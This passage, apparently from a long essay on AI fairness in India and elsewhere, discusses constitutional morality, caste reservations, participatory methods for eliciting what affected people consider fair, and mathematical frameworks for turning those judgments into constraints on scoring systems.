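Such limits can come from within a country as well as from foreign treaties. On 4 November 1948, Ambedkar told India's Constituent Assembly that Indian democracy was only "top dressing" on undemocratic soil, and that the people had yet to learn constitutional morality. He took that term from George Grote, a 19th-century English historian of Greece, who used it to mean a deep respect for constitutional forms combined with freedom to criticise those in power.

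Judges later invoked constitutional morality against prevailing social norms. *Constitutional morality and the future of minority rights in India*, from the People's Union for Civil Liberties (PUCL), describes three Supreme Court judgments of September 2018 that put constitutional morality above popular morality. One decriminalised gay sex, another decriminalised adultery, and the third, decided 4–1, lifted a ban on women aged 10 to 50 entering the Sabarimala temple in Kerala (Mohanty, 2026, *Sabarimala case*). The court had upheld the law against gay sex in 2013, partly because the law affected so few people, but by 2018 the court saw their small number as a reason to protect them.

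Scholars disagree about whether Ambedkar meant anything like this. Mehta thinks he meant a way of doing politics, in which citizens restrain themselves, accept disagreement, distrust anyone who claims to speak for the people, and stay loyal to the process even when they dislike the result. Ambedkar cared greatly about equality, but he opposed writing socialism into the constitution because he thought later generations should be free to decide. Ajay Kumar, however, concludes that Ambedkar's concept and the court's are almost identical.

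*In Defence of “Constitutional Morality”* (Bhaskar, 2026) starts from the constitution's text, which allows the state to limit certain rights, including free speech and religious freedom, on grounds of "morality" without defining the word. If morality meant majority opinion, a minority would have these rights only when the majority approved. Ambedkar described customary morality as "only another name for moral stagnation". Bhaskar also cites a 1946 passage in which Ambedkar wrote that habits of constitutional morality were essential but that the social outlook of the governing class mattered most. Bhaskar takes this to widen the concept, but it seems to narrow it, since Ambedkar treated that social outlook as separate from constitutional morality. Mehta's reading of the phrase is more convincing, though Bhaskar's argument about minorities does not depend on what Ambedkar meant by it.

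The doctrine may not last. In April 2026 the government's Solicitor General called it "vague and subjective", according to The Leaflet's *Should ‘Constitutional Morality’ be discarded?*. The Leaflet's *If Sabarimala Falls, It Will Not Fall Alone* (2026) warns that rejecting it would threaten the reasoning behind gay and transgender rights. A nine-judge bench finished hearing the Sabarimala questions in May, and Bar & Bench reports that a ruling is likely by 18 December.

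A designer should therefore rely on the constitution's articles more than on the doctrine of constitutional morality. Article 17 abolishes untouchability, and Article 15 forbids the state from discriminating by caste. A company that refuses to build caste rank into its matching software can cite both articles, whatever judges decide about the doctrine. Indians wrote these rules, so nobody can easily dismiss the refusal as foreign.

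Neither the doctrine nor the articles determine whether the number should be 50 jobs or 80. Mehta points out that the constitution accommodates people who radically disagree about reservations. On Mehta's reading, Ambedkar's idea adds a standard for the process. People can reasonably accept a fairness constraint they dislike if it was chosen through a fair procedure and they remain free to argue against it and get it changed.

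### A universal minimum

The obvious compromise is to set a minimum standard that applies everywhere and leave the rest to each society. The standard would forbid systems that enforce a social hierarchy, and local institutions would choose the fairness constraint, how much deviation from it to allow, and any quotas.

The compromise looks easy until someone writes the rule down. Let $x_D$ and $x_B$ be two job applications that differ only in one having a Dalit surname and the other a Brahmin one, and let $h$ be the score a system gives. There are two ways to forbid caste discrimination:

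$$h(x_D)=h(x_B)\qquad\text{or}\qquad h(x_D)\ge h(x_B)$$

The equality constraint forbids any difference in treatment, including a preference for Dalits. If it applied to the final decision as well as the score, it would outlaw India's reservations. The inequality constraint forbids only treating Dalits worse, so it permits reservations, but it doesn't protect a Brahmin who loses a job because of them. The current US Justice Department would insist on something like the equality constraint for race, while Indian public institutions need the inequality constraint for caste.

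A minimum that both countries could accept would have to require less. It could forbid systems from treating people worse because others regard their group as inferior, and leave open whether a society may also give that group a preference. The 1965 convention comes close to this, since it forbids discrimination but makes an exception for special measures. The minimum should also require notice of a decision and a way to appeal. It could not require every company to report results by ethnicity, because French law would prevent this.

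At present, companies often set the norms by default when they choose what their products will refuse. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents that found broad agreement on five principles, including justice and fairness. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented. The documents also differed about what the principles meant, so they agreed less than it appeared. For example, two people can both endorse fairness while one means an unbiased procedure and the other means a fair share of the benefits.

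Treaties have a better claim because governments from most of the world negotiated and ratified them, but they face a milder form of the same objection. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned that a declaration of human rights might express only the values of Western Europe and America. Eight countries abstained when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration the next year. One was South Africa, whose government was building apartheid. Most South Africans could not vote, so the abstention was weak evidence of what they thought.

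That case suggests an answer to the charge of value imposition. A minimum does impose values on people who believe in caste or racial hierarchy, but without one, the hierarchy imposes its own standard on those at the bottom. People who lose a privilege under the minimum can still vote, argue and apply for jobs on equal terms, while those whom a hierarchy shuts out of schools, jobs and public life have much less power to change it. This argument justifies only a thin minimum. It does not support a company that wants to export demographic parity, a four-fifths threshold or any other detailed preference as if it were a human right.

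Even a thin minimum can be wrong. Gabriel points out that past societies accepted serious injustices and that ours may be doing the same, so it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality. Those who set a minimum should therefore publish their reasons, include people from the groups it is meant to protect, and review it on a fixed date. But a fixed date may not ensure a real review. India's constitution originally reserved seats in legislatures for Dalits and tribal groups for ten years, and Parliament has extended the arrangement every decade since. The extensions may reflect a continuing need, or the reviews may have become a formality.

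Above the minimum, a public university in India can follow the quotas set by law. A private lender has no such rule, and neither the national majority nor the lender's managers have a good claim to decide alone what Dalit borrowers should accept as fair. The lender would have to ask Dalit borrowers and the other people its decisions affect, and explain publicly if it then chose something other than what they favored.

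## Asking people through surveys, workshops and deliberation

A lender that wants to know what Dalit borrowers would accept as fair has to decide whom to invite, what to ask them and what to do with the answers. Supporters of elicitation think people should be consulted before anyone chooses a fairness constraint, because afterwards they can only object to an existing system. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Boston, where software proposed new school start times meant to reduce racial disparities. The designers had overlooked values and constraints that mattered to the people affected. Those people objected, and the city never adopted the plan.

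Lee and colleagues add that people often know their own needs better than designers do. People who share a principle still tend to disagree about the thresholds and trade-offs that a program has to specify, so a designer cannot work these out from the principle alone. These reasons for asking people hold only if people have opinions to report, the organisers reach the right people, and the answers affect the system.

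### A British procedure from start to finish

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, publishes a detailed procedure for civil servants called *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023). It starts from the premise that ideas of fairness vary within and between cultures.

The project team first lists the people its system could affect and considers how its own members' backgrounds differ from theirs. It then decides how much say those people will have. A companion workbook, *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), describes four levels:

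| Level | What people can do | A suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Learn about decisions | Newsletter |
| Consult | Comment on topics the team has chosen | Online survey |
| Partner | Help to set the topics and share in decisions | Focus group |
| Empower | Set the agenda and make decisions | Citizens' jury of 12 to 24 people |

People should have more say when the system is riskier or when the team has little in common with them.

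Next, the team completes an impact assessment, using a form from *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2023). The first questions are about whether AI is the right solution at all, and later ones cover discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. The team must also say how it defines the outcome the system predicts, and whether that definition is "fair, reasonable, and widely acceptable". It should ask affected people about the definition "where appropriate". On the form, the team records the date, the members involved and the outsiders consulted. It reviews its answers after building the model and again after the system goes live, and sets dates for public consultation.

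The project team itself chooses the fairness metric during design and development, after considering the system's intended use, the technical limits and the law. It then publishes a plain-language Fairness Position Statement that explains the metric and the reasons for choosing it, so that affected people can review it.

Affected people may therefore help to define who counts as qualified, which can move many places from one group to another. But they learn only after the decision whether the team chose equal opportunity or demographic parity. A team could easily correct this by first publishing a draft statement that shows how many places each group would get under each metric. The words "where appropriate" are a bigger weakness, because they let a team consult nobody. The form also has no separate space for what the outsiders asked for or what the team changed in response.

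In one of the training exercises, civil servants play invented patients and step forward or back according to how each patient would probably experience health care. This may make officials more aware of discrimination, but it cannot replace asking patients, since an official playing a poor patient can only guess what that patient would say.

### How WeBuildAI turned opinions into votes

WeBuildAI was an early attempt to put people's judgments directly into an algorithm. Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Staff chose a recipient for each donation, often based on convenience, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be more equitable, but volunteers would have to drive further because many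 donors are in wealthier areas.

Over a year, 23 people from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations took part. Lee and colleagues first chose the factors the algorithm could use, such as distance, local poverty and the time since a recipient's last donation. They took these from earlier research with the charity's stakeholders, keeping those that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data.

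Each participant then compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program estimated how much weight that participant gave to each fact. The result was a personal model that could score any recipient:

$$u_i(x)=\beta_i^{\top}x$$

Here $x$ lists the facts about a recipient and $\beta_i$ lists participant $i$'s weights. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. They looked at example decisions from both models and picked the model that represented them better.

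When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The rankings are combined using the Borda rule: with $m$ recipients, each model's top-ranked recipient gets $m-1$ points, the second gets $m-2$, and so on down to 0 for the last. A staff member sees the recipients with the most points, along with each one's average rank among donors, volunteers and the other groups, and makes the final decision.

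In a test on records of past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without losing efficiency. Participants felt that their models represented their beliefs and considered the combined algorithm fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions. But people who spend a year helping to build an algorithm may trust it more than others would, and the test could not show how staff and volunteers would respond to it in daily use.

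The Borda rule also gives power to whoever draws up the list of options. Suppose ten models rank pantries P and Q, and six rank P first, so P gets the food. Then pantry R is added. The six rank the pantries P, Q, R and the other four rank them Q, R, P. P gets 12 points, Q gets 14 and R gets 4, so Q now gets the food, although no model's ranking of P against Q has changed. Adding an unpopular fairness constraint to a ballot could change the winner in the same way.

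*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that combining people's preferences cannot support democratic control of an algorithm. Its case study is school assignment in San Francisco, where families ranked schools and an algorithm used the rankings to assign places. The algorithm was supposed to be transparent, efficient and fair, but it fell short on all three in practice. Ranking schools also gives a family no way to ask for a better one in its own neighbourhood.

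*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems assembled from parts that different people contribute, and suggests WeBuildAI's voting method as one way for the contributors to govern them. The researchers did not test this, because they assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

### Kiva's employees and its borrowers

Workshops can reveal concerns that would not appear on a ballot of fairness metrics. Kiva is an American non-profit through which people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers, and it has reached 79 countries. Its recommender system influences which loans each lender sees, and therefore which borrowers get funded. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues held three workshops with nine Kiva employees between December 2024 and June 2025. The employees listed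 what would make search results or an email of suggested loans fair, picked the three most important factors, and discussed how each would affect lenders and borrowers.

One employee pointed out that a clear photo of a smiling face probably attracts more money. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. A third worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which loans deserved support. The researchers organised these concerns with organisational justice, a theory from workplace research that covers how people are treated and how decisions are made as well as who gets what:

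| Kind of justice | What employees worried about | Some proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Portraying borrowers with dignity | Features of photos, quality of information |
| Procedural | How far Kiva should steer lenders | Share of lenders who search for themselves |
| Distributive | Who gets funded and who bears the risk | Risk to lenders against benefit to borrowers |

A parity constraint would cover only part of the last row. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, similarly argue that people may see a system as unjust even when it meets a formal criterion, for example because nobody explained its decision. They plan interviews to study this but have no data yet.

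When Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues asked for three key indicators, popular choices included funding rates for loans that were close to their deadline or nearly complete, and lender conversion, which is roughly how many people become regular lenders. One employee argued that more returning lenders would eventually mean more funded borrowers. The total number of funded borrowers may rise, but lenders might return more often because the site shows them the kinds of borrower they already favour, while other borrowers wait longer.

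Borrowers might have noticed this, but none took part. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that they had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons and that involving borrowers would raise logistical, linguistic and ethical difficulties. So the workshops show what Kiva's employees think is fair to borrowers. The researchers plan to turn the indicators into a dashboard for the same employees.

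### Seven hundred people in four Asian cultures

For a much larger project, the Re³Culture dataset, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited over 700 members of the cultures concerned, in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their paper, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, is about which values chatbots should respect. It doesn't study fairness constraints, but a lender would face the same problems in recruiting people and choosing questions.

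They selected participants by considering ethnicity, residence, language, family background and how people described themselves, rather than nationality alone, and accepted those whose answers together showed long familiarity with the culture. They recruited more than 150 people for each culture, seeking a range of ages and genders, as well as of regions in China and ethnic groups in Singapore. This screening makes sense for studying a culture, but a bank that used it to choose whom to consult would leave out recent migrants, who also need loans.

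The researchers took scenarios from real chatbot conversations and earlier datasets. They used a language model, GPT-5.2, to discard questions that facts alone could answer and situations that seemed unrealistic. They also kept only questions to which language models gave different answers when playing members of different cultures. Participants then chose from the remaining questions, and could answer one only if they had rated it at least 4 for importance to their culture, distinctiveness and realism.

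Selecting for distinctiveness twice makes the dataset good for studying how cultures differ, but the dataset would exaggerate how much they disagree in general. The first selection also depends on how language models portray each culture. Yao and colleagues found that models playing members of a culture gave less varied answers than real people, and that these answers reflected some subgroups more than others.

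Yao and colleagues concluded that estimating a culture's values requires people from that culture who represent a broad range of its groups. Their estimates shifted when they substituted people from another culture or restricted the sample to certain subgroups. A company therefore cannot safely replace a broad survey of Indians with simulated responses or a survey of a few hundred graduates in Bengaluru.

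General questionnaires about values also poorly predicted what people prioritized in a particular situation, and priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Researchers would therefore learn little about how Indians want a bank to lend by asking whether they value equality. People with different priorities could also reach similar answers, so Yao and colleagues recommend asking about the priorities directly. For example, two people might both want 80 of 200 places to go to Dalits, one as compensation for past exclusion and the other because the qualification test is poor, but only the first would still want 80 if the test improved.

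### How the question changes the answer

Even with a concrete case, one extra fact can change what people think is fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, surveyed 85 people, mostly with some technical training, about AI that detects cancer in two racial groups. In one example, a model trained only on Race A is right 88% of the time, and one trained only on Race B is right 78% of the time. Respondents rated the fairness of three combined systems:

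| System | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Both at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Each at its own level | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, respondents preferred a combined system that was equally accurate for both races. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, respondents gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. This is odd, because the first system in the table is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Respondents may have doubted that anyone could build it, or they may have treated the separate models as a starting point and disliked departures from it.

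The apparent cause of the gap mattered too. If the race with higher accuracy also had three or twenty times as much training data, respondents no longer showed a statistically significant preference for keeping the gap.

Of the 380 people who started the survey, 194 finished, and Tong and colleagues kept fewer than half of those. They removed people who rushed, rated almost everything the same, or changed their answers substantially when a question was repeated. Excluding them makes the results clearer, but it also removes people who have no settled view, and a lender would need to know how many of its borrowers had no settled view.

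Information about what people deserve can also affect survey answers. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Saxena, Huang and colleagues asked Americans to judge ways of dividing $50,000 between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. Respondents tended to prefer a division in proportion to the rates. But a repayment rate is evidence both of what a borrower deserves and of how useful the loan is to the lender, so the result doesn't show which of these respondents cared about. A survey could separate the two by telling some respondents that a borrower missed payments because of a failed harvest.

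Many people also struggle to understand fairness metrics, as the low pass rates in the four-country survey showed, and they may accept rules they have misunderstood. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) found that people who understood a fairness rule least also felt least negative about it. If Dalit borrowers don't object to equalized odds, it may only be because nobody has explained it well.

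The best-tested remedy is to present counts instead of percentages within groups. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined 35 articles about a related kind of probability problem. About 4% of people answered correctly when given percentages, and about 24% did when given counts. "50 of the 100 qualified Dalits get a place" should therefore be easier to understand than a formula or a rate. Since most people still answered incorrectly when given counts, a survey also needs worked examples and a comprehension test.

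Some people form an opinion only when asked for one. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a research agenda for online democracy, treats this as part of elicitation. A practitioner interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), who had worked on a system for allocating resources, reported that many participants had very different priorities by the end of the process. For example, someone might start out caring only about resources near their own home. Lee and colleagues also thought that how they built the models might have influenced the beliefs they recorded.

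Such changes are welcome if people have learned about other people's needs, but they could also come from the wording or order of the questions. To check, a lender could give the same facts to two randomly chosen groups in different formats, then ask both groups again a month later. If the format changed the answers, neither group's answers would be a sound basis for choosing a constraint.

### Who is missing from the room

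Organisers tend to hear from people who are easy to reach. 412 Food Rescue recruited donors, volunteers and recipient organisations by emailing its contact list, and all the participants were white except one, who was Asian. Staff at the recipient organisations represented the people who ate the food, because the charity had no contact details for these people and Lee and colleagues thought they knew too little about how deliveries worked. But people can judge whether food should go to the poorest neighbourhoods without knowing how it is delivered.

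Choosing people at random avoids relying on volunteers, but small panels can still miss minorities. A random jury of 12 Indians has an 11% chance of including no Dalits and a 38% chance of including at most one. The best remedy is to reserve places for the groups most affected and recruit their members separately. Yao and colleagues found that results shifted when they left out subgroups, which is good evidence that this can change the result. *Part One* of the Turing workbooks also recommends paying people and providing transport and childcare. This is sensible advice, but the workbook gives no trial evidence of how much each measure helps.

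People who take part in a discussion may still be ignored. Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2019), in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World*, analysed transcripts of village assemblies in southern India and found that women were less likely than men to speak, set the agenda or get a relevant answer from officials. Quotas for women on village councils did little to make women speak more, but made them more likely to be heard. If caste works in the same way, a panel on lending would need Dalits among the people running it as well as its members.

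### Consultation that changes nothing

*The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of taking part if repeated consultations have no tangible result. Sometimes the person who writes the algorithm barely meets the people consulted. The practitioner who described participants' changing priorities said colleagues had often talked to the participants, but "I hardly got to talk to them at all".

Participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that a consultation influenced the decision. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), Benjamin Olken reported an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages, where some chose development projects at meetings of representatives and others by direct vote. Direct voting made villagers far more satisfied but had much less effect on which projects the villages chose. A company could likewise make borrowers happier by consulting them about a fairness constraint,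 then use the one it had already planned to use.

The most promising remedy is for an organisation to commit itself before the first meeting by publishing the metric it intends to use and the decisions that are still open. Afterwards, it would publish what participants asked for, what it changed and why it rejected the rest. No trial shows that this works for fairness metrics, but it would at least let outsiders see when a consultation had changed nothing. WeBuildAI goes further by using participants' models to rank the possible recipients of every donation, although staff still make the final decision.

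### Keeping disagreement visible

Suppose ten people say how many of the 200 places should go to Dalits. The two Dalits in the group say 100, and the other eight say 50. The average is 60, which nobody proposed, and it hides the split along caste lines.

Voting does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide whether to give each person or each group equal weight, and that is itself a question of fairness. For example, if the eight non-Dalits rank the options 50, 80, 100 and the two Dalits rank them in the opposite order, the Borda rule gives 16 points to 50, 10 to 80 and 4 to 100 when each person counts equally. When the two groups count equally, all three options tie.

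The lender should therefore keep every individual answer and publish the results for each group that is large enough to protect its members' identities. Yao and colleagues kept individual answers, and WeBuildAI shows staff each group's average rank. In the example, the full rankings would also show that 80 is everyone's second choice, which the average hides. There is good evidence that combined figures can hide differences between subgroups, but much less evidence that organisations make better decisions after seeing those differences.

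### Whether asking has changed a system outside the West

None of these projects shows that asking people changed a fairness intervention in use outside the West. The Turing procedure is for British civil servants, WeBuildAI involved a charity in Pittsburgh, and Re³Culture is a dataset. Kiva comes closest because it serves borrowers around the world, but its workshops involved only employees, and the dashboard is still only planned. Governments in India and Indonesia have consulted villagers on a large scale, including many with little schooling, which suggests that people's ability to take part is not the obstacle.

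A lender in India could test elicitation without much new technology. It would publish the fairness constraint it planned to use, consult borrowers, and publish their answers along with any revision. If borrowers wanted a different constraint, the lender could introduce the revised version in a random half of its branches and compare the two halves on who got loans and how many rejected applicants appealed successfully. If the lender kept its original constraint, the published answers would show whether borrowers had agreed with it or the lender had ignored them.

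## Turning people's judgments into a constraint and counting the cost

After Dalit borrowers have told a lender what they would accept as fair, its engineers still need a condition they can write into software. Individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people, could provide one, but it needs a measure of how similar any two people are. Ilvento (2019) argues in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* that the lack of such a measure has kept the idea out of practice. Most people could say whether two loan applicants deserve the same treatment, even though few could say whether the applicants are 0.3 or 0.4 apart.

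Several methods start from that easier question. Ilvento proposed approximating the measure from the judgments of one knowledgeable arbiter who has no explicit biases, which is a strong assumption in a dispute about caste. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to learn it from human judgments about American defendants. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) links people who are judged equally deserving, and needs judgments on only a small sample of them.

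### Comparing two people

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, do without the measure and turn the answers directly into constraints. A participant looks at two people, A and B, and picks one of four answers. Here $h$ is a person's chance of a favourable decision:

| Answer | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Treat A and B the same | $h(A)=h(B)$ |
| Treat A at least as well as B | $h(A)\ge h(B)$ |
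| Treat B at least as well as A | $h(B)\ge h(A)$ |
| No requirement | None |

Participants don't need to know any mathematics, and they don't have to agree with each other. But sometimes only a useless model, such as one that gives everybody the same chance, would satisfy every answer exactly. Jung and colleagues therefore add two allowances. The first, $\gamma$, is the largest gap that doesn't count as a violation. If A should do at least as well as B, but A has a 50% chance and B has 80%, the gap is 0.3, so with $\gamma=0.1$ the violation is 0.2. The second, $\eta$, limits the average violation over all the pairs, with each pair weighted by the share of participants who asked for that constraint. A program then looks for the most accurate model within both limits.

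The weighting puts minorities at a disadvantage. If only the two Dalits on a panel of ten want a pair protected, a violation of 0.4 on that pair counts for 0.08, the same as a violation of 0.1 on a pair that only the other eight want protected.

Jung and colleagues tried the method with 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data, a set of Florida court records that fairness researchers often use, and said whether a system predicting reoffending should treat the two equally. Some students' constraints were much harder to satisfy than others. Without any constraints, the best model was wrong 32% of the time. Meeting the most demanding students' constraints exactly raised the error to 50%, no better than tossing a coin, while other students' constraints allowed large reductions in unfairness for only slightly more error. With $\gamma$ at 0.3, more constraints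 generally led to more error, but the error varied by nearly eight percentage points even among students who set about 16.

The students set 1,432 constraints, and roughly a quarter of them accounted for all the loss of accuracy. Accuracy here meant correctly predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol. If a student discounted Black defendants' records because of heavy policing, the resulting constraints would conflict with the arrest data and could easily be among those that reduced accuracy. Dropping that quarter could therefore remove judgments meant to correct for heavy policing. Jung and colleagues also warn against basing policy on the results, because the students were not people subject to such a system.

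### Comparing two systems

Metric elicitation asks people to compare whole systems instead. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, assume that everyone has an implicit way of scoring a system's faults. For two groups, A and B, it is

$$\Psi=(1-\lambda)\sum_i a_i r_i+\lambda\sum_i b_i\,\big|r_i^{A}-r_i^{B}\big|$$

Here $r_i$ is the overall rate of one kind of error, such as rejecting qualified people, and $r_i^A$ is its rate in group A. The weight $a_i$ measures how bad that error is, and $b_i$ measures how bad it is for its rate to differ between groups. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much gaps between groups matter compared with errors. Someone who puts all the $b$ weight on wrongful rejections wants equal opportunity, and someone who divides it between wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances wants equalized odds.

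The questions come in three rounds. In the first, both groups have the same error rates in every system, so the answers depend only on $a$. In the second, the systems treat everyone in one group identically, for instance by accepting them all, and differ in how they treat the other group, so the answers reveal $b$. The third round is used to find $\lambda$. Within each round, every few answers halve the range of possible values.

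The method can still need many answers. At the precision Hiranandani and colleagues used in their simulations, their formulas imply several hundred comparisons for two groups and thousands for five. The simulated respondents were programs that followed the formula perfectly. A human panel would not have the patience to answer that many questions, nor would it answer them as consistently.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran the first test with people. Ten participants compared systems for diagnosing cancer by how many cancers they missed and how many false alarms they raised. The answers implied that a missed cancer was from about twice to 31 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the participant. These weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's next 15 choices. None of the ten could give a ratio with full confidence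 when asked directly, which is a good reason to infer it from choices. But all ten thought missed cancers were worse, so one fixed ratio for everyone might also have predicted most of the choices, which Ali and colleagues did not test.

Their study also had no groups, so it tested only the part of the method unrelated to fairness. The fairness part has another weakness for a country with quotas, because the gap $|r^A-r^B|$ is the same whichever group is worse off. The formula therefore cannot describe someone who objects to a gap only when Dalits lose by it. Jung and colleagues' "at least as well" answer can express that objection.

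### Preferences that comparisons miss

Some ideas of fairness concern the whole pattern of decisions. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) give the example of dividing two equally useful goods between two people. Someone who wants each person to get one can't say who should get the first good without knowing who gets the second. If a survey makes people choose a recipient for each good separately, this person's answers look like those of someone with no preference, and a program that learns from them may give both goods to the same recipient. Flanigan and Si prove that in such cases no number of these questions can reveal what the person wants.

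They show that a preference for proportional shares can disappear in the same way. A wish to reserve 60 of 200 places for Dalits might therefore not show up in thousands of answers about which of two applicants should get a place. The Pittsburgh food charity's participants answered questions of this type, one donation at a time, but they also saw how long it had been since each recipient's last donation, which gave them some information about the overall pattern. Asking people to compare whole systems largely avoids the problem.

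Flanigan and Si suggest letting people say that they are torn or indifferent, which considerably reduced the number of questions needed in their simulations. Another option is to ask people about the rule itself. Participants in *I think this is fair* chose their own metrics and set the largest acceptable deviation for each, from 0% to 100%, in sessions that averaged about 110 minutes. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 people turned plain-language ideas about fair credit ratings into numerical criteria. A small panel of borrowers could do this, but quick comparisons are more practical for a survey of thousands.

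### The smallest change that meets a new standard

Shah starts from a system that already scores people between 0 and 1, and asks how much those scores must change to meet a newly elicited standard. The standard combines similarity judgments about which people are comparable with tolerance judgments about how far apart their scores may be. Together they form a graph with a point for each person and a line between every two comparable people, labelled with the largest score gap allowed.

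Allowed gaps add up along the lines. If A and B may differ by 0.1, and so may B and C, then A and C may differ by at most 0.2, even if nobody compared them. Let $\rho(u,v)$ be the smallest such total over all routes between $u$ and $v$, capped at 1 (and equal to 1 if no route connects them). If $h_u$ is a person's current score, the smallest change that meets the standard is

$$r(h)=\tfrac12\max_{u,v}\big[\,|h_u-h_v|-\rho(u,v)\,\big]_+$$

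The bracket is how far a gap exceeds its limit, or zero if it does not. The formula takes the largest excess and halves it, because the two people's scores can each move half the distance. The result, $r(h)$, is the most that anyone's score has to change.

To find the new scores, the procedure gives each person a ceiling and a floor:

$$L_u=\min_v\{h_v+\rho(u,v)\},\qquad U_u=\max_v\{h_v-\rho(u,v)\}$$

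The ceiling $L_u$ is the highest score that $u$ could have without exceeding the allowed gap above anyone's current score, and never more than $u$'s own. The floor $U_u$ is the equivalent lower limit. The new score is halfway between them. Take A, B and C with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the limits of 0.1 described above:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
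| Floor | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| New score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The required change is 0.1, because A and C are 0.4 apart and the two lines together allow only 0.2. Checking each line separately would give a change of only 0.05, because each gap is 0.1 too large. Ordinary route-finding algorithms can do the calculation quickly for large pools.

The cost of moving between two standards depends on the direction. Over all the scores that satisfy an old standard, the worst case is

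$$D(\text{old}\to\text{new})=\tfrac12\max_{u,v}\big[\rho_{\text{old}}(u,v)-\rho_{\text{new}}(u,v)\big]_+$$

If the old standard lets two people's scores differ by 0.4 and the new one by only 0.1, the cost is 0.15. Scores of 0 and 0.4, for example, become 0.15 and 0.25. Going from the new standard to the old one has a cost of zero, because scores within 0.1 of each other are already within 0.4. A system built for a strict society would therefore pass unchanged in a lenient one. People there might still object that a good repayment record should earn a much higher score, and a standard made only of upper limits cannot require that.

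### Committing before the local standard is known

Shah's next example has four people with scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The old standard allows the scores of each neighbouring pair to differ by up to 1/3. The system is moving to a new community, and the designer knows of two standards that might apply there. Under the first, the scores of persons 1 and 2 may differ by at most 1/6, and so may those of persons 3 and 4. Under the second, the limit of 1/6 applies only to persons 2 and 3.

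| What the scores must satisfy | New scores | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate only | 1/12, 1/4, 3/4, 11/12 | 1/12 |
| First candidate and the old standard | 1/6, 1/3, 2/3, 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Both candidates | 1/4, 5/12, 7/12, 3/4 | 1/4 |

Meeting the first candidate alone pulls each protected pair together, but it widens the middle gap to 1/2, which breaks the old standard. Keeping the old standard too requires persons 1 and 4 to move further, which doubles the cost. Satisfying both candidates limits all three neighbouring gaps to 1/6, so the two ends can be at most 1/2 apart, and the cost is three times that of the first candidate alone. Meeting the second candidate alone would also cost only 1/12. A designer who doesn't know which candidate applies, and wants to be safe under either, therefore incurs three times the cost of one who knows.

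Shah proves that, with $n$ people, satisfying every candidate standard can require up to $n-1$ times the change that the most demanding candidate would require alone. The extra change builds up along chains of comparable people, each time the chain switches from one candidate's limits to another's. With five people, scores evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and an allowed gap of 0.05, either of two alternating standards requires changing scores by up to 0.1, while satisfying both requires changes of up to 0.4. The five scores then run only from 0.4 to 0.6, so they barely distinguish one person from another. Keeping an old standard while adopting one known new standard requires less change, with a worst-case multiple of $n/2$, rounded down.

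The factor $n-1$ is almost a million for a bank with a million customers, but no standard of this kind requires a change of more than 0.5, since giving everyone a score of 0.5 satisfies them all. The factor can therefore be that large only when a single standard requires a tiny change. Larger tolerances also limit the factor, because a chain matters only if its allowed gaps add up to less than 1. If every allowed gap is at least 0.1, the factor cannot exceed 9, however many customers there are. The factor also stays bounded if people's records vary only within a fixed range, provided that the standard covers every pair and uses one tolerance. Many people in a crowded pool are then directly comparable, which shortens the long chains.

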